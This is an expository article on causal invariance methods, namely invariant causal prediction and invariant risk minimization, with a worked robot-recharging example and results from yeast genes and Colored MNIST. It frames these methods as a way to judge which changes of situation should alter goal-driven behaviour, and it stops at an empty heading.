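# Causal Invariance as a Test of Which Changes of Situation Matter to Goal-Driven Behavior

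## The question and the causal terms it needs

A relation between variables is causally invariant if it stays the same across different surroundings because it reflects how some variables cause another, and not just which variables tend to occur together. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use causal invariance to separate the features of a situation that affect an outcome from those that only accompany it. A feature is any property that can differ between cases, such as a battery level or the color of a lamp. The same method might help determine, when a system acts differently in two situations, whether the difference between the situations warranted the change in behavior.

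Suppose a system gathers resources in one setting and leaves them alone in another. It may have no drive to gather resources, where a *drive* is a disposition to pursue an outcome across situations, rather than a response to particular cues. Or it may have the drive, but the settings differed in a relevant way, perhaps because it already had enough in the second one or because more would not have helped its goal. The observation alone fits both explanations. Someone who turns down food at one o'clock after eating at noon still has the drive to eat, but someone who eats only in rooms with blue wallpaper may be responding to a cue.

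Deciding whether a system has a drive therefore requires a rule for which differences between situations count, fixed before the behavior is observed. Otherwise, an observer could explain away any counterexample by declaring some difference relevant afterwards. The rule must allow some differences, or anything that stops eating when full would be judged to have no drive. A change of situation is *substantive* if the behavior's goal gives a reason to respond to it. Invariant causal prediction, invariant risk minimization and causal representation learning may provide such a rule, since each relies on relations or mechanisms that stay the same while the surroundings vary. All three use a few common causal terms.

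### Mechanisms, interventions and environments

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, each giving one variable as a function of its direct causes and noise. In the notation of *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026), a paper on what comparisons between settings can reveal about causes,

$$X_i := f_i(PA(X_i), U_i)$$

Here $PA(X_i)$, the "parents" of $X_i$, are its direct causes, and $U_i$, the noise, stands for influences the model leaves out. The sign := marks a one-way assignment, from causes to effect. An equation together with its noise is the *mechanism* of the variable on its left.

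The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill, leaving out the noise. The gas level equals the knob setting if someone has connected the gas, and zero otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. The meat cooks according to the flame if it is on the grill. The knob causes the flame only indirectly, through the gas level. Removing the gas level from the model would make the knob a direct cause, because directness depends on which variables the model includes.

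An *intervention* replaces one or more mechanisms and leaves the others as they were. In the simplest case it sets a variable to a value. Pour kerosene into the grill, light it, and suppose this gives a low flame whatever the knob and the igniter are doing. The equation for the flame drops out and "flame = low" takes its place. With the knob on high the gas level stays high, but the meat comes out rare: the change travels downstream to the effects of the flame and never upstream to its causes. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) works with a broader notion, on which any change to a variable's equation or to its noise distribution is an intervention, and that is the notion in use here. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) writes the general case as

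$$p_{do(f_i \to \tilde f_i)}(x_1,\dots,x_N) = \tilde p(x_i \mid \tilde{Pa}_i)\prod_{j\neq i} p(x_j \mid Pa_j)$$

The joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable. Intervening on $f_i$ swaps one factor, and all the others stay put.

Setting a variable differs from observing it. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ share a common cause and neither affects the other. Then seeing $X = x$ is evidence about $Y$, so $P(Y \mid X = x)$ differs from $P(Y)$. But if someone sets $X$ to $x$, the common cause no longer affects $X$, so $P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = P(Y)$, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains.

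An *environment* is a setting that yields its own distribution of data, such as one building, one hospital or one experimental condition. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the examples of ten countries and of successive blocks of time in economic data. In causal terms, environments differ because something has intervened on some of the equations. These interventions need not be planned. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, are mostly interested in cases where the interventions are unknown and poorly controlled. The *target* is the variable whose dependence on features is under study. A relation between features and target is *invariant* if it stays the same across a stated set of environments, so a claim of invariance includes the set it covers.

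### Autonomy and modularity

All of this assumes that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. Economists worked on this idea long before machine learning researchers did. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, called it *autonomy* and credited the term to Ragnar Frisch. His example is a car driven at a series of speeds on a flat, dry road. These tests would give a very accurate relation between pressure on the gas pedal and top speed, good enough to drive by. Yet the relation could fail as soon as any working part of the car changed, because it depends on many other relations holding at the same time. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have far more autonomy with respect to the car, since they describe some parts of it regardless of what happens in the others.

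A relation with little autonomy can still fit the data well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two equations, $Y = aX + U$ and $Z = bX + cY + V$. Substituting the first into the second gives $Z = dX + W$, where $d = b + ac$ and $W = cU + V$. Both versions imply the same correlations among $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. If $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and $c = 3$, the slope $d$ is 7. But if an intervention holds $Y$ fixed, the slope of $Z$ on $X$ drops to 1, so the substituted equation is wrong, while $Z = bX + cY + V$ still holds. Haavelmo called such substituted relations *confluent* and held that they can never be more autonomous than the relations they are derived from. He also insisted that an equation's form does not reveal its autonomy. Finding autonomous relations takes knowledge of the world, and he called it "an art".

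He also made two points that later users of the idea sometimes leave out. The first is that autonomy comes in degrees, depending on how large a class of possible structures the relation would survive, and is relative, since a more basic system may lie underneath. The second is that autonomy differs from persistence. A fragile relation may hold for decades if nothing disturbs it, so a long record of stability shows only that the relation survived the disturbances that occurred.

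The property is now called *modularity*, a term associated above all with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Peters and colleagues call structural equations autonomous if replacing any one of them leaves the others unchanged. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, traces the operation to a 1943 paper in which Haavelmo simulated a government policy by modifying a single equation and keeping the rest. Later economists "wiped out" the equation altogether, and the *do* notation required little further change. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) adds the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, an empirical conjecture that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few causal factors at once.

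Modularity can fail, though. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) treats it as an assumption about the system that careful equation-writing cannot guarantee, and gives the example of an immune system that modifies its own response to a virus. A robot that keeps learning would be similar, because a change in its surroundings would also change the equation for its policy some weeks later. Economists have had a similar worry since Robert Lucas blamed failed forecasts on models whose equations shifted along with government policy. Pearl answers that when an intervention has side effects, we should ask about the whole intervention, side effects included, rather than about the one variable it was meant to change. This is logically correct, but it helps only someone who knows what the side effects are.

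Modularity implies that the relation between a target and its direct causes is invariant as long as nothing changes the target's own mechanism. Bühlmann notes that Haavelmo already saw this, but that no one seriously studied the reverse inference, from invariance to causes, until Peters and colleagues did.

### A robot that decides whether to recharge

Consider a robot with one task per shift. The example is constructed, so its numbers hold by stipulation. The robot gets 10 for finishing the task, and a trip to the charger costs 1. It finishes with probability 0.95 if it starts with a full battery or makes the trip, and with probability 0.3 if the battery is low and it does not. Near the robot hangs a lamp. It is on mostly when the battery is low, because both depend on the shift schedule. As equations:

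- battery := $f_B$(schedule, noise)
- lamp := $f_L$(schedule, noise)
- trip := the robot's policy, applied to what it observes
- finish := $f_F$(battery, trip, noise)
- return := 10 × finish − trip

A *policy* is a rule that maps each observation to an action or to a probability for each action. The *return* is the total reward that follows from acting. Finish and trip each take the value 1 or 0. The lamp affects nothing in the robot's world, so the battery, the finish and the return would be the same without it. A badly trained robot could still react to the lamp, since a policy may use anything the robot observes. The lamp would then be a cause of the robot's action but irrelevant to what the action achieves.

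| Battery | Trip to charger | Chance of finishing | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | No | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| Full | Yes | 0.95 | 8.5 |
| Low | No | 0.3 | 3 |
| Low | Yes | 0.95 | 8.5 |

A trip to the charger lowers the robot's return by 1 when the battery is full and raises it by 5.5 when the battery is low. A robot that pursues the return will therefore recharge on some shifts and not on others. An observer who sees it visit the charger daily in one building and hardly ever in another cannot conclude that it lacks a drive to keep itself charged without knowing what differs between the buildings.

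### A cause, a mechanism and a correlate

Suppose the second building has newer batteries that are seldom low. For a single shift, this is a change in the *value of a cause*. The battery reads full where it would have read low, and without a trip the chance of finishing rises from 0.3 to 0.95. The function $f_F$ is the same in both buildings, and only its argument has changed. Over many shifts, one can also describe the newer batteries as an intervention on $f_B$, the battery's own mechanism. Some mechanism has therefore changed even here, so a description of "a changed mechanism" is incomplete unless it specifies which variable's mechanism changed.

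Or the charger may differ. Suppose someone has disconnected it in the second building, so that the robot can still make the trip, with the same drawbacks, but the trip no longer charges the battery. Now $f_F$ is different, because on a low battery the chance of finishing is 0.3 with or without the trip. Even if the battery is low as often as in the first building and the robot behaves as before, the results will be worse. This is a change in a *mechanism*, here the one that determines whether the robot finishes.

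Finally, the second building may have its lamp on a timer, which replaces only $f_L$. A lit lamp is then no longer evidence of a low battery, but the battery, the charger and the chance of finishing are unchanged. The lamp is a *mere correlate*. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in image recognition, where a program may learn to label green landscapes as cows because most of its training photographs show cows in pastures. The paper calls a correlation spurious when one does not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Here, a *spurious feature* is one that predicts the target in some environments through a relation that does not hold across the stated set of environments.

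In Haavelmo's terms, the link between lamp and battery is confluent because it depends on $f_B$, $f_L$ and the schedule together. It may persist for years if none of them changes. Haavelmo also distinguished a factor's *potential* influence, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor did, from its *factual* influence, which is how much of the variation in a given dataset comes from it. The charger's connection has a large potential influence on finishing, but its factual influence is zero in records from buildings where every charger works, so no analysis of those records alone could show that it matters.

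### What the prediction methods hold fixed

A recharging robot should track its battery level, but a common account of substantive and superficial features wrongly classes that level as superficial. On this account, a feature is substantive if changing it alters the causal mechanism, and superficial if not. A low battery does not alter $f_F$, which already covers both full and low batteries, so the battery level falls in the same class as the lamp. Only the disconnected charger would count as substantive.

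The prediction methods instead hold the target's mechanism fixed and look for its inputs. Peters and colleagues allow interventions on any variable except the target, because these leave the distribution of the target given all of its direct causes unchanged. Bühlmann requires that an environment neither act directly on the target nor change the mechanism between the features and the target, and adds that it should ideally shift the distribution of the features. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* makes the same assumption and explicitly allows environments to intervene on the target's parents. A building with better batteries is therefore a valid and useful environment for these methods, because it changes an input while leaving $f_F$ unchanged. Arjovsky and colleagues loosen the requirement a little. In their leading example, an environment may change the equations of the other variables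 in any way and the variance of the target's noise up to a bound, but it may not change the function that produces the target.

The building with the dead charger breaks the assumption. On shifts with a low battery and a trip to the charger, the robot finishes 95 percent of the time in a normal building and 30 percent in this one. In the other three rows of the table, the rates are the same in both buildings. With enough data, a test of invariance across the two buildings would reject battery and trip as the causes of finishing because of that one row, although they are the correct causes. The problem is the choice of environments, since the method is not meant to compare settings in which the target is produced differently. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* does allow interventions on the target, and notes that many other approaches do not address them.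 How behavior should adapt to a changed mechanism is a separate question from which inputs a fixed mechanism has.

We can bring the charger back inside the method by making its connection a variable. The gas grill example already includes a variable of this kind, "gas connected", which is an ordinary cause with the values yes and no. With "charger connected" on the list, the robot finishes with probability 0.95 if the battery is full, or if the robot makes the trip and the charger works, and with probability 0.3 otherwise. That equation holds in both buildings, so disconnecting the charger now changes the value of a cause rather than the mechanism. Which kind of change it is therefore depends on the modeler's choice of variables, much as Haavelmo's remark about the relativity of autonomy would suggest. But adding variables to the list never makes the lamp a cause of finishing, because turning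 it on or off by hand would not change the robot's chances.

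## How invariant causal prediction selects features

Investigators often cannot switch a feature like the lamp on and off to see what changes, because the data already exist or the feature is beyond their control. Invariant causal prediction, introduced by Peters and colleagues in 2015, relies on differences between environments instead. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) describes these differences as mimicking the effect of an intervention. The method needs a target, a list of candidate features, and data on all of them from at least two environments. It returns features that are probably direct causes of the target, but often it returns none.

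### The procedure

Peters and colleagues assume that there is some set of features, $S^*$, given which the target has the same distribution in every environment. For a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$,

$$P_e(Y \mid X_{S^*}) = P_{e'}(Y \mid X_{S^*}) \quad \text{for all } e, e' \in \mathcal{E}$$

The features may follow any distribution in each environment. In the linear version, which takes up most of the paper, the target is a weighted sum of the features in $S^*$ plus noise, and the weights and the noise distribution are the same in every environment. As long as no environment involves an intervention on the target, its direct causes can serve as $S^*$.

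Nobody knows $S^*$ beforehand, so the procedure tries every possibility:

1. List every subset of the features, including the empty set and the full list.
2. For each subset $S$, test whether the distribution of the target given the features in $S$ is the same in all environments. Reject $S$ if the test finds a difference at significance level $\alpha$, which is the highest rate at which the test may reject a hypothesis that is true (commonly 5 percent).
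3. Intersect the subsets that survive, and report the features that belong to all of them.

For the empty set, the test simply compares the target's overall distribution between environments.

The third step is there because several subsets usually survive. Peters and colleagues call the features in any truly invariant set *plausible causal predictors*. The *identifiable causal predictors* are those common to all such sets:

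$$S(\mathcal{E}) = \bigcap \{S : S \text{ is invariant across } \mathcal{E}\}$$

The direct causes always pass the invariance test, but so do many larger sets. Given the direct causes, any other feature that is not an effect of the target adds no information about the target, so including it leaves the relation invariant. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* shows that when environments vary enough, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes and none of the target's direct or indirect effects. The direct causes are then both the smallest invariant set and the intersection of all invariant sets. If the environments vary less, more sets pass and the intersection can only shrink. Adding environments never shrinks the intersection, and with a single environment it is empty.

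### Two buildings

The target is whether the robot finishes its task without charging. The robot stays away from the charger during the trial, so it finishes with probability 0.95 on a full battery and 0.3 on a low one. The candidate features are the battery level and whether the lamp is on. In building A, the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the battery is low and 0.1 if it is full. In building B, these two probabilities are reversed.

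The chance of finishing, given each subset of features, comes out as follows.

| Features in the set | Building A, battery low 50% of the time | Building B, battery low 50% of the time | Building B, battery low 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.43 |
| Battery | 0.95 full, 0.3 low | 0.95 full, 0.3 low | 0.95 full, 0.3 low |
| Lamp | 0.365 on, 0.885 off | 0.885 on, 0.365 off | 0.75 on, 0.32 off |
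| Battery and lamp | 0.95 full, 0.3 low, lamp on or off | 0.95 full, 0.3 low, lamp on or off | 0.95 full, 0.3 low, lamp on or off |

In the first case, the battery is low half the time in both buildings. The set containing only the lamp fails the invariance test. When the lamp is on in building A, the battery is low nine times out of ten, so the robot finishes with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.365. In building B, that probability is 0.885. The other three sets pass, including the empty set, which passes because the robot's overall finishing rate is 0.625 in both buildings. The procedure selects only the features that appear in every passing set, so it selects nothing, although the battery plainly matters.

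Suppose building B also has older batteries, which are low 80 percent of the time. The overall rate there drops to 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.43, so the empty set fails. Only {battery} and {battery, lamp} pass, and their intersection is {battery}. Reversing the lamp was enough to rule it out as a sufficient predictor, but the method could not show that the battery matters until the battery levels changed too.

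These probabilities are exact, but in practice they must be estimated from samples. With 100 shifts per building, a standard comparison of 0.625 with 0.43 at the 5 percent level rejects the empty set about four times in five. With 20 shifts per building, it rejects the empty set only about one time in four. When the empty set isn't rejected, the output is empty again.

### The guarantee against false selections

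Write $\hat{S}$ for the set that the procedure reports from a sample. Peters and colleagues prove that

$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

If the test accepts $S^*$, then $S^*$ is one of the sets being intersected, so the output contains only members of $S^*$. A valid test rejects $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$, so at $\alpha = 0.05$ the output contains no false cause at least 95 percent of the time. This holds however many subsets are tested, because only the test of $S^*$ has to be correct. Accepting another set by mistake may remove true causes from the output, but it cannot add false ones.

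A selected feature is probably a cause, but an unselected feature may be one too, so changes in unselected features may still be substantive. In the first version of the two buildings, an observer who treated every unselected feature as superficial would have put the battery in the same class as the lamp.

For the guarantee to hold, $S^*$ must be the set of direct causes, so no environment may change the target's mechanism, and no hidden factor may affect both the target and its observed causes. The test must also be valid, but nobody needs to know which features the interventions targeted, or how. Peters and colleagues propose two tests for the linear case. The first fits a regression on all environments but one, checks whether its predictions hold in the remaining environment, and repeats this for each environment. The second is faster. It fits a single regression to the pooled data and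 compares the mean and variance of the prediction errors between environments.

The faster test can miss real differences. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, construct a case with one true cause and a second feature that is a noisy copy of it. The slope of the target on the copy is 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. A regression on the pooled data gives a slope of 0.5 and errors with the same distribution in both environments, so the copy passes. The true cause also passes, so the intersection of the passing sets is empty. This mistake only loses a discovery, but wrongly rejecting the direct causes is worse because the guarantee then no longer holds. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* reports a calibration study in which two natural test designs with a nominal 5 percent error rate rejected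 truly invariant sets 49 percent and 100 percent of the time. The design that the paper adopts rejects them less often, but still more than 5 percent of the time.

When the assumptions hold, the error control works in practice. Peters and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets from each of 100 kinds of linear system. Their method kept the rate of false selections at or below 5 percent, while every competing method's rate reached 40 percent or more. However, its caution made it less successful at recovering the exact set of causes. A competitor that exploits non-Gaussian noise did this best in 54 of the 100 settings, compared with 23 for invariant causal prediction.

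### How much the environments must vary

For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues give conditions under which the identifiable predictors are exactly the direct causes. One sufficient condition is a separate intervention on each feature that sets it to a value other than its usual mean. A single additional environment can also be sufficient if it randomly rescales or shifts the noise of all the features at once. For almost all values of the coefficients, one intervention on one feature is enough if that feature is a direct cause of the target, all the other direct causes affect it, and it affects none of them. An intervention on an effect of the target only rules out that effect as a cause.

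The requirement about the mean is needed because the effects of features can cancel. Suppose the target is $X_2 + X_3$ plus noise, and $X_3$ is $-X_2$ plus noise that has the same distribution as $X_2$. Setting either feature to zero, its usual mean, leaves the target's distribution unchanged, so the empty set passes and the procedure selects no features. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* describes a related problem, in which one cause pushes the target into a region where the other causes have no effect. The robot's charger can do this. If the robot recharged on every shift, it would finish with probability 0.95 on any battery, and differences between the buildings' batteries would not affect the target. The trial therefore keeps the robot away from the charger.

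A feature further up the causal chain can also pass the test in place of a direct cause. Suppose we add the shift schedule to the features. In both buildings the battery is low on 90 percent of night shifts and 10 percent of day shifts, but building B has more night shifts. Then the robot finishes with probability 0.365 at night and 0.885 by day in both buildings, so {schedule} passes, as does {battery}. The two sets share no features, so their intersection is empty. To exclude the schedule, we need an environment that changes how the battery depends on it, such as a building with older batteries.

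The schedule is a cause of finishing, but an indirect one. *Perturbation graphs, invariant causal prediction and causal relations in psychology* compares invariant causal prediction with a simpler design, in which researchers intervene on one variable after another and record which others change. That design finds direct and indirect causes without separating them, while invariant causal prediction looks for the direct ones. The difference may matter little for judging a robot's behavior, since a schedule that drains the battery can be a good reason to expect a low battery. It does mean, though, that a variable can be relevant without being a direct cause.

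Outside such constructed cases, too little variation is probably the most common reason for an empty result. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that the output easily collapses to the empty set when there are too few interventions.

### A test on yeast genes

Peters and colleagues tried the method on data where its results could be checked against later experiments. The dataset records the activity of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains, each with one gene deleted. They treated the ordinary samples as one environment and the deletion strains as the other. They took each gene in turn as the target and left out any strain in which that gene was deleted, since the deletion would be an intervention on the target.

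To avoid predicting an experiment from its own result, the researchers divided the deletion strains into three blocks. To predict whether gene X affects gene Y, they used only the two blocks that did not include the deletion of X. They then checked the prediction against the held-out strain, counting it as correct if deleting X pushed the activity of Y into the top or bottom 1 percent of its range in ordinary yeast. About 9.2 percent of all pairs meet this standard, so random guessing would be correct about 9.2 percent of the time.

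The 6,170 genes had too many subsets to test them all, so a conventional regression method first picked ten candidate causes for each target, and the procedure tested subsets of at most three. The researchers kept a result only if it singled out one gene and at least one subset fitted the data reasonably well. Eight cause-target pairs passed at a significance level of 0.01, corrected for the number of deleted genes, and six of them were correct. Each competing method got only one or two of its eight top-ranked pairs right. Random guessing would get more than four of eight right less than once in a thousand tries.

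This is good evidence that invariance picks out causes better than correlation does, at least in this dataset. It is weaker evidence for the guarantee, because at that significance level there should be a 99 percent chance of no mistakes, and there were two. Peters and colleagues say the assumptions of linearity and no hidden causes probably fail here, but a single noisy measurement may also have misclassified a correct pair. When they relaxed the requirement that some subset fit well, the score fell to 9 out of 21. The check also counts indirect effects as correct, so it doesn't show whether the selected genes are direct causes. Bühlmann points out that eight findings among thousands of genes is very few. He also reports a later analysis of the same data that ranked the candidate pairs. The first five were all correct, as were seven of the first nine.

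### When the assumptions fail

An environment that intervenes on the target, like the building with the dead charger, usually leaves no invariant set, so with enough data the procedure reports no causes. The same happens if the true relation is strongly nonlinear and the test assumes a linear one. An empty output can also mean that the environments were too similar, and the list of accepted subsets helps distinguish this from an intervention on the target. If such interventions are rare, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting a subset that is invariant in all but a few environments, which requires choosing in advance how many exceptions to allow.

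Hidden causes are a subtler problem. Suppose cold nights both drain the robot's battery and slow its motors, and nobody records the temperature. A low battery is usually due to cold in building A and to age in building B. It therefore predicts slow motors in A but not in B, so the chance of finishing on a low battery differs between the buildings and {battery} fails the invariance test. Peters and colleagues show that even with hidden causes, if no effects cancel by accident and the system's variables do not influence the environment, any feature the procedure selects is still a cause of the target with high probability, though possibly an indirect one. A hidden factor that affects only the target, in the same way everywhere, is harmless because it counts as noise.

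Forming the environments by sorting cases according to an effect of the target is far more dangerous. Suppose a supervisor often complains when the robot fails to finish, and files most shifts with a complaint in one archive and most of the others in a second. If an analyst treats the archives as two environments, {battery} fails the invariance test, because at any battery level the first archive holds more failures. But {complaint} passes, since the filing depends only on whether there was a complaint, and so does {battery, complaint}. The intersection of the passing sets is {complaint}, so the analyst wrongly concludes that complaints cause the robot to fail, and more data would only reinforce the error.

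Splitting the data by a variable that the target cannot affect is safe. Peters and colleagues did this with records of 4,739 American school pupils, where the target was whether a pupil later earned a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils by whether they lived within ten miles of a four-year college, which was settled before anyone graduated. Of 8,192 subsets of features, 1,565 passed the invariance test. The pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree were the two features whose effects could be distinguished from zero. No experiment exists to check this result. An investigator must still choose among the safe ways to split the data.

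### Cost and extensions

The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so twenty features give about a million subsets and thirty about a billion. The procedure can stop early if the empty set passes or if two accepted sets have nothing in common, because the output will then be empty. Otherwise, one can limit the size of the subsets or, as in the yeast study, screen the features first. Screening weakens the guarantee to $1 - 2\alpha$ if it misses a true cause with probability at most $\alpha$.

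Gu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-trivial invariant set exists, even with two environments, linear relations and unlimited data. Unless P = NP, every algorithm for this problem has a worst-case running time that grows faster than any polynomial in the number of features, though particular cases may still be manageable. Zhang and colleagues ask, for each feature, how close to invariant a set can be without it. If even the best such set is far from invariant, the feature must belong to every invariant set, and these are the features the intersection is meant to find. Their optimization method can discard whole families of subsets without testing each one, though it isn't guaranteed to finish quickly. In their experiments, it detected more true causes than the original tests did.

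Other work relaxes the linear model. Zhang and colleagues list versions that handle nonlinear relations and categorical, count or censored outcomes, as well as a Bayesian version and one that uses neural networks. The general hypothesis is that, given the features in $S$, the environment provides no further information about the target. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* notes that no test of this kind is valid for every possible distribution. More flexible methods therefore still depend on assumptions, though these are less visible.

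Bühlmann describes a different compromise, *anchor regression*, for when the environments may affect the target directly or hidden causes are present. It splits the prediction error into a part that the environment can explain and a remainder, and multiplies the first part by a weight $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary least squares, and larger values protect against larger shifts of the kind already seen in the data. In general the result no longer identifies causes, but no linear predictor has a lower worst-case error over those shifts. Like the original method, anchor regression needs a list of measured features, which images and text do not come with.

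## How invariant risk minimization learns features from raw data

Suppose the robot sees its surroundings only through a camera, and each image shows the battery gauge, the lamp and a stretch of wall. Invariant causal prediction would have to treat every pixel as a candidate feature. A 100-by-100 image has 10,000 pixels and therefore $2^{10000}$ subsets. Testing them all would be impossible, and it would not help anyway, because no subset of pixels is the battery level. If the camera turns slightly, the pixels that showed the needle now show the wall. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causation happens between the things the camera records, not between pixels, which makes a causal graph over pixels an awkward assumption.

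Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a function that computes features from the raw input, and uses the differences between environments to determine which features the function should compute.

### One classifier for every environment

IRM splits a predictor into two parts. A *representation* $\Phi$ turns the raw input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. The *risk* $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. The ideal version of IRM solves

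$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

The sum is the total error over the training environments. The constraint means that $w$ must be the best classifier on the features computed by $\Phi$ in each environment separately. For the usual error measures, this holds exactly when the average of the target given the features is the same in every environment where those feature values occur. Invariant causal prediction is stricter because it compares the target's whole distribution.

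In the two buildings where the battery is low half the time and the lamp's relation to it reverses, a representation that uses only the lamp violates the constraint, and one that uses the gauge satisfies it. A representation that gives every image the same value also satisfies it, because the robot finishes equally often in both buildings. IRM selects the representation with the lowest error among those that satisfy the constraint. The mean squared error is 0.129 with the gauge and 0.234 with the constant, so IRM selects the gauge. Invariant causal prediction selected nothing from the same data, but it caps the rate of false selections, which IRM does not.

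### A cause, an effect and changing noise

Arjovsky and colleagues explain the idea with three variables:

$$X_1 := N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y := X_1 + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 := Y + N(0, 1)$$

Here $N(0, \sigma^2)$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The task is to predict $Y$ from its cause $X_1$ and its effect $X_2$. The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Ordinary regressions give these coefficients:

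| Regression of $Y$ on | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 on $X_1$, 0.909 on $X_2$ | 0.048 on $X_1$, 0.952 on $X_2$ |

Only the regression on the cause keeps the same coefficient. The coefficients in the other regressions change because how useful $X_2$ is depends on how much $Y$ varies compared with the noise that $X_2$ adds.

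Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is ordinary training, which minimizes average error on the pooled data. With equal amounts of data from the two environments, it gives $X_1$ a coefficient of 0.0625 and $X_2$ a coefficient of 0.9375. Its mean squared error is about 0.94, while regression on $X_1$ alone has an error of 15. The effect, $X_2$, is therefore by far the better predictor on the training data, and it remains so until something intervenes on it. If someone sets $X_2$ to a million, the pooled regression is wrong by more than 900,000, while the regression on $X_1$ is as accurate as before.

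Several older methods also miss the regression on $X_1$. Invariant causal prediction rejects it because the noise in $Y$, and therefore the regression's error, has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Methods that select features with the same distribution everywhere discard $X_1$ because its variance changes. Minimizing the error in the worst training environment also fails. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the training errors, and the regression that minimizes any such average puts a large weight on $X_2$.

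*Against All Likelihood* (2026) uses the same example to defend the search for invariance on three grounds. The regression on $X_1$ recovers the process that generated $Y$, holds under every permitted change and predicts well in new environments. Later critics of IRM constructed cases in which some of these properties hold without the others.

### The penalty that IRMv1 adds

The ideal objective contains a search within a search, since every candidate representation requires finding the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a practical version, IRMv1:

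$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

In this version, $\Phi$ is the entire predictor. The first term, $R^e(\Phi)$, is the ordinary training error in environment $e$. In the second term, $w$ is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the prediction. The gradient $\nabla$ measures how fast the error in $e$ would change if $w$ moved away from 1. If scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce that error, the gradient is nonzero and its square adds to the total. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this penalty counts relative to the training error, and when $\lambda = 0$, IRMv1 is the same as ERM.

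Arjovsky and colleagues also tried a more obvious penalty, the distance between $w$ and the best classifier in each environment, but on the three-variable example it led the search away from the correct answer. If $\Phi$ shrinks $X_2$ almost to nothing, the best classifier compensates with a huge weight, so the penalty becomes very large near the correct answer. The gradient penalty changes smoothly there.

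For the three-variable example, we can work out the penalty by hand. For squared error, it is zero when $E[(\hat{Y} - Y)\hat{Y}] = 0$ in each environment, where $\hat Y$ is the prediction. For $\hat{Y} = aX_1 + bX_2$, this becomes

$$\sigma^2 (a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b) + b^2 = 0$$

If this holds for two different values of $\sigma^2$, both the bracket and $b^2$ must be zero, so $b = 0$ and $a$ is either 0 or 1. The solution with $a = 0$ always predicts zero, and the error term rules it out. That leaves $a = 1$, which is the regression on the cause, so two environments are enough to find it.

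But that assumes a very large $\lambda$. The ERM solution has a total error of about 1.9 over the two environments and a penalty of 0.69, while the regression on the cause has a total error of 30 and no penalty. The regression on the cause therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 41. If the variances were 10 and 11 instead, $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 1,500, because the ERM solution would be so close to optimal in both environments that its penalty would almost vanish. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proves more generally that if the training environments are very similar and spurious features allow a low error, the penalty can stay small during training and become large in the test environments. This is a defect of the penalty, since the ideal constraint would rule out the ERM solution however small the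 difference between the environments.

### Colored MNIST

To test IRMv1 on images, Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. They put the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, then flipped each label with probability 0.25, so the shape of a digit can predict its label at most 75 percent of the time. They assigned red to one class and green to the other, and colored each image to match its resulting label with probability 0.8 in one training environment, 0.9 in the other, and 0.1 in the test environment.

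| Method | Accuracy in training environments (%) | Accuracy in test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on gray images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without color | 75 | 75 |

ERM mostly learned the color, and it failed when the colors reversed. IRMv1 gave up some accuracy in training and came within about six points of a network that never saw color. Still, two-thirds accuracy is a modest success on a task with two classes and two colors. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the IRMv1 network's settings, such as $\lambda$, partly by its accuracy in the test environment, which gave it an advantage. Kamath and colleagues reran the experiment with random settings and squared error. IRMv1 still had a lower test error than ERM, but the network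 that scored best on the training objective did worse in the test environment than one that always predicts zero.

### Too few environments

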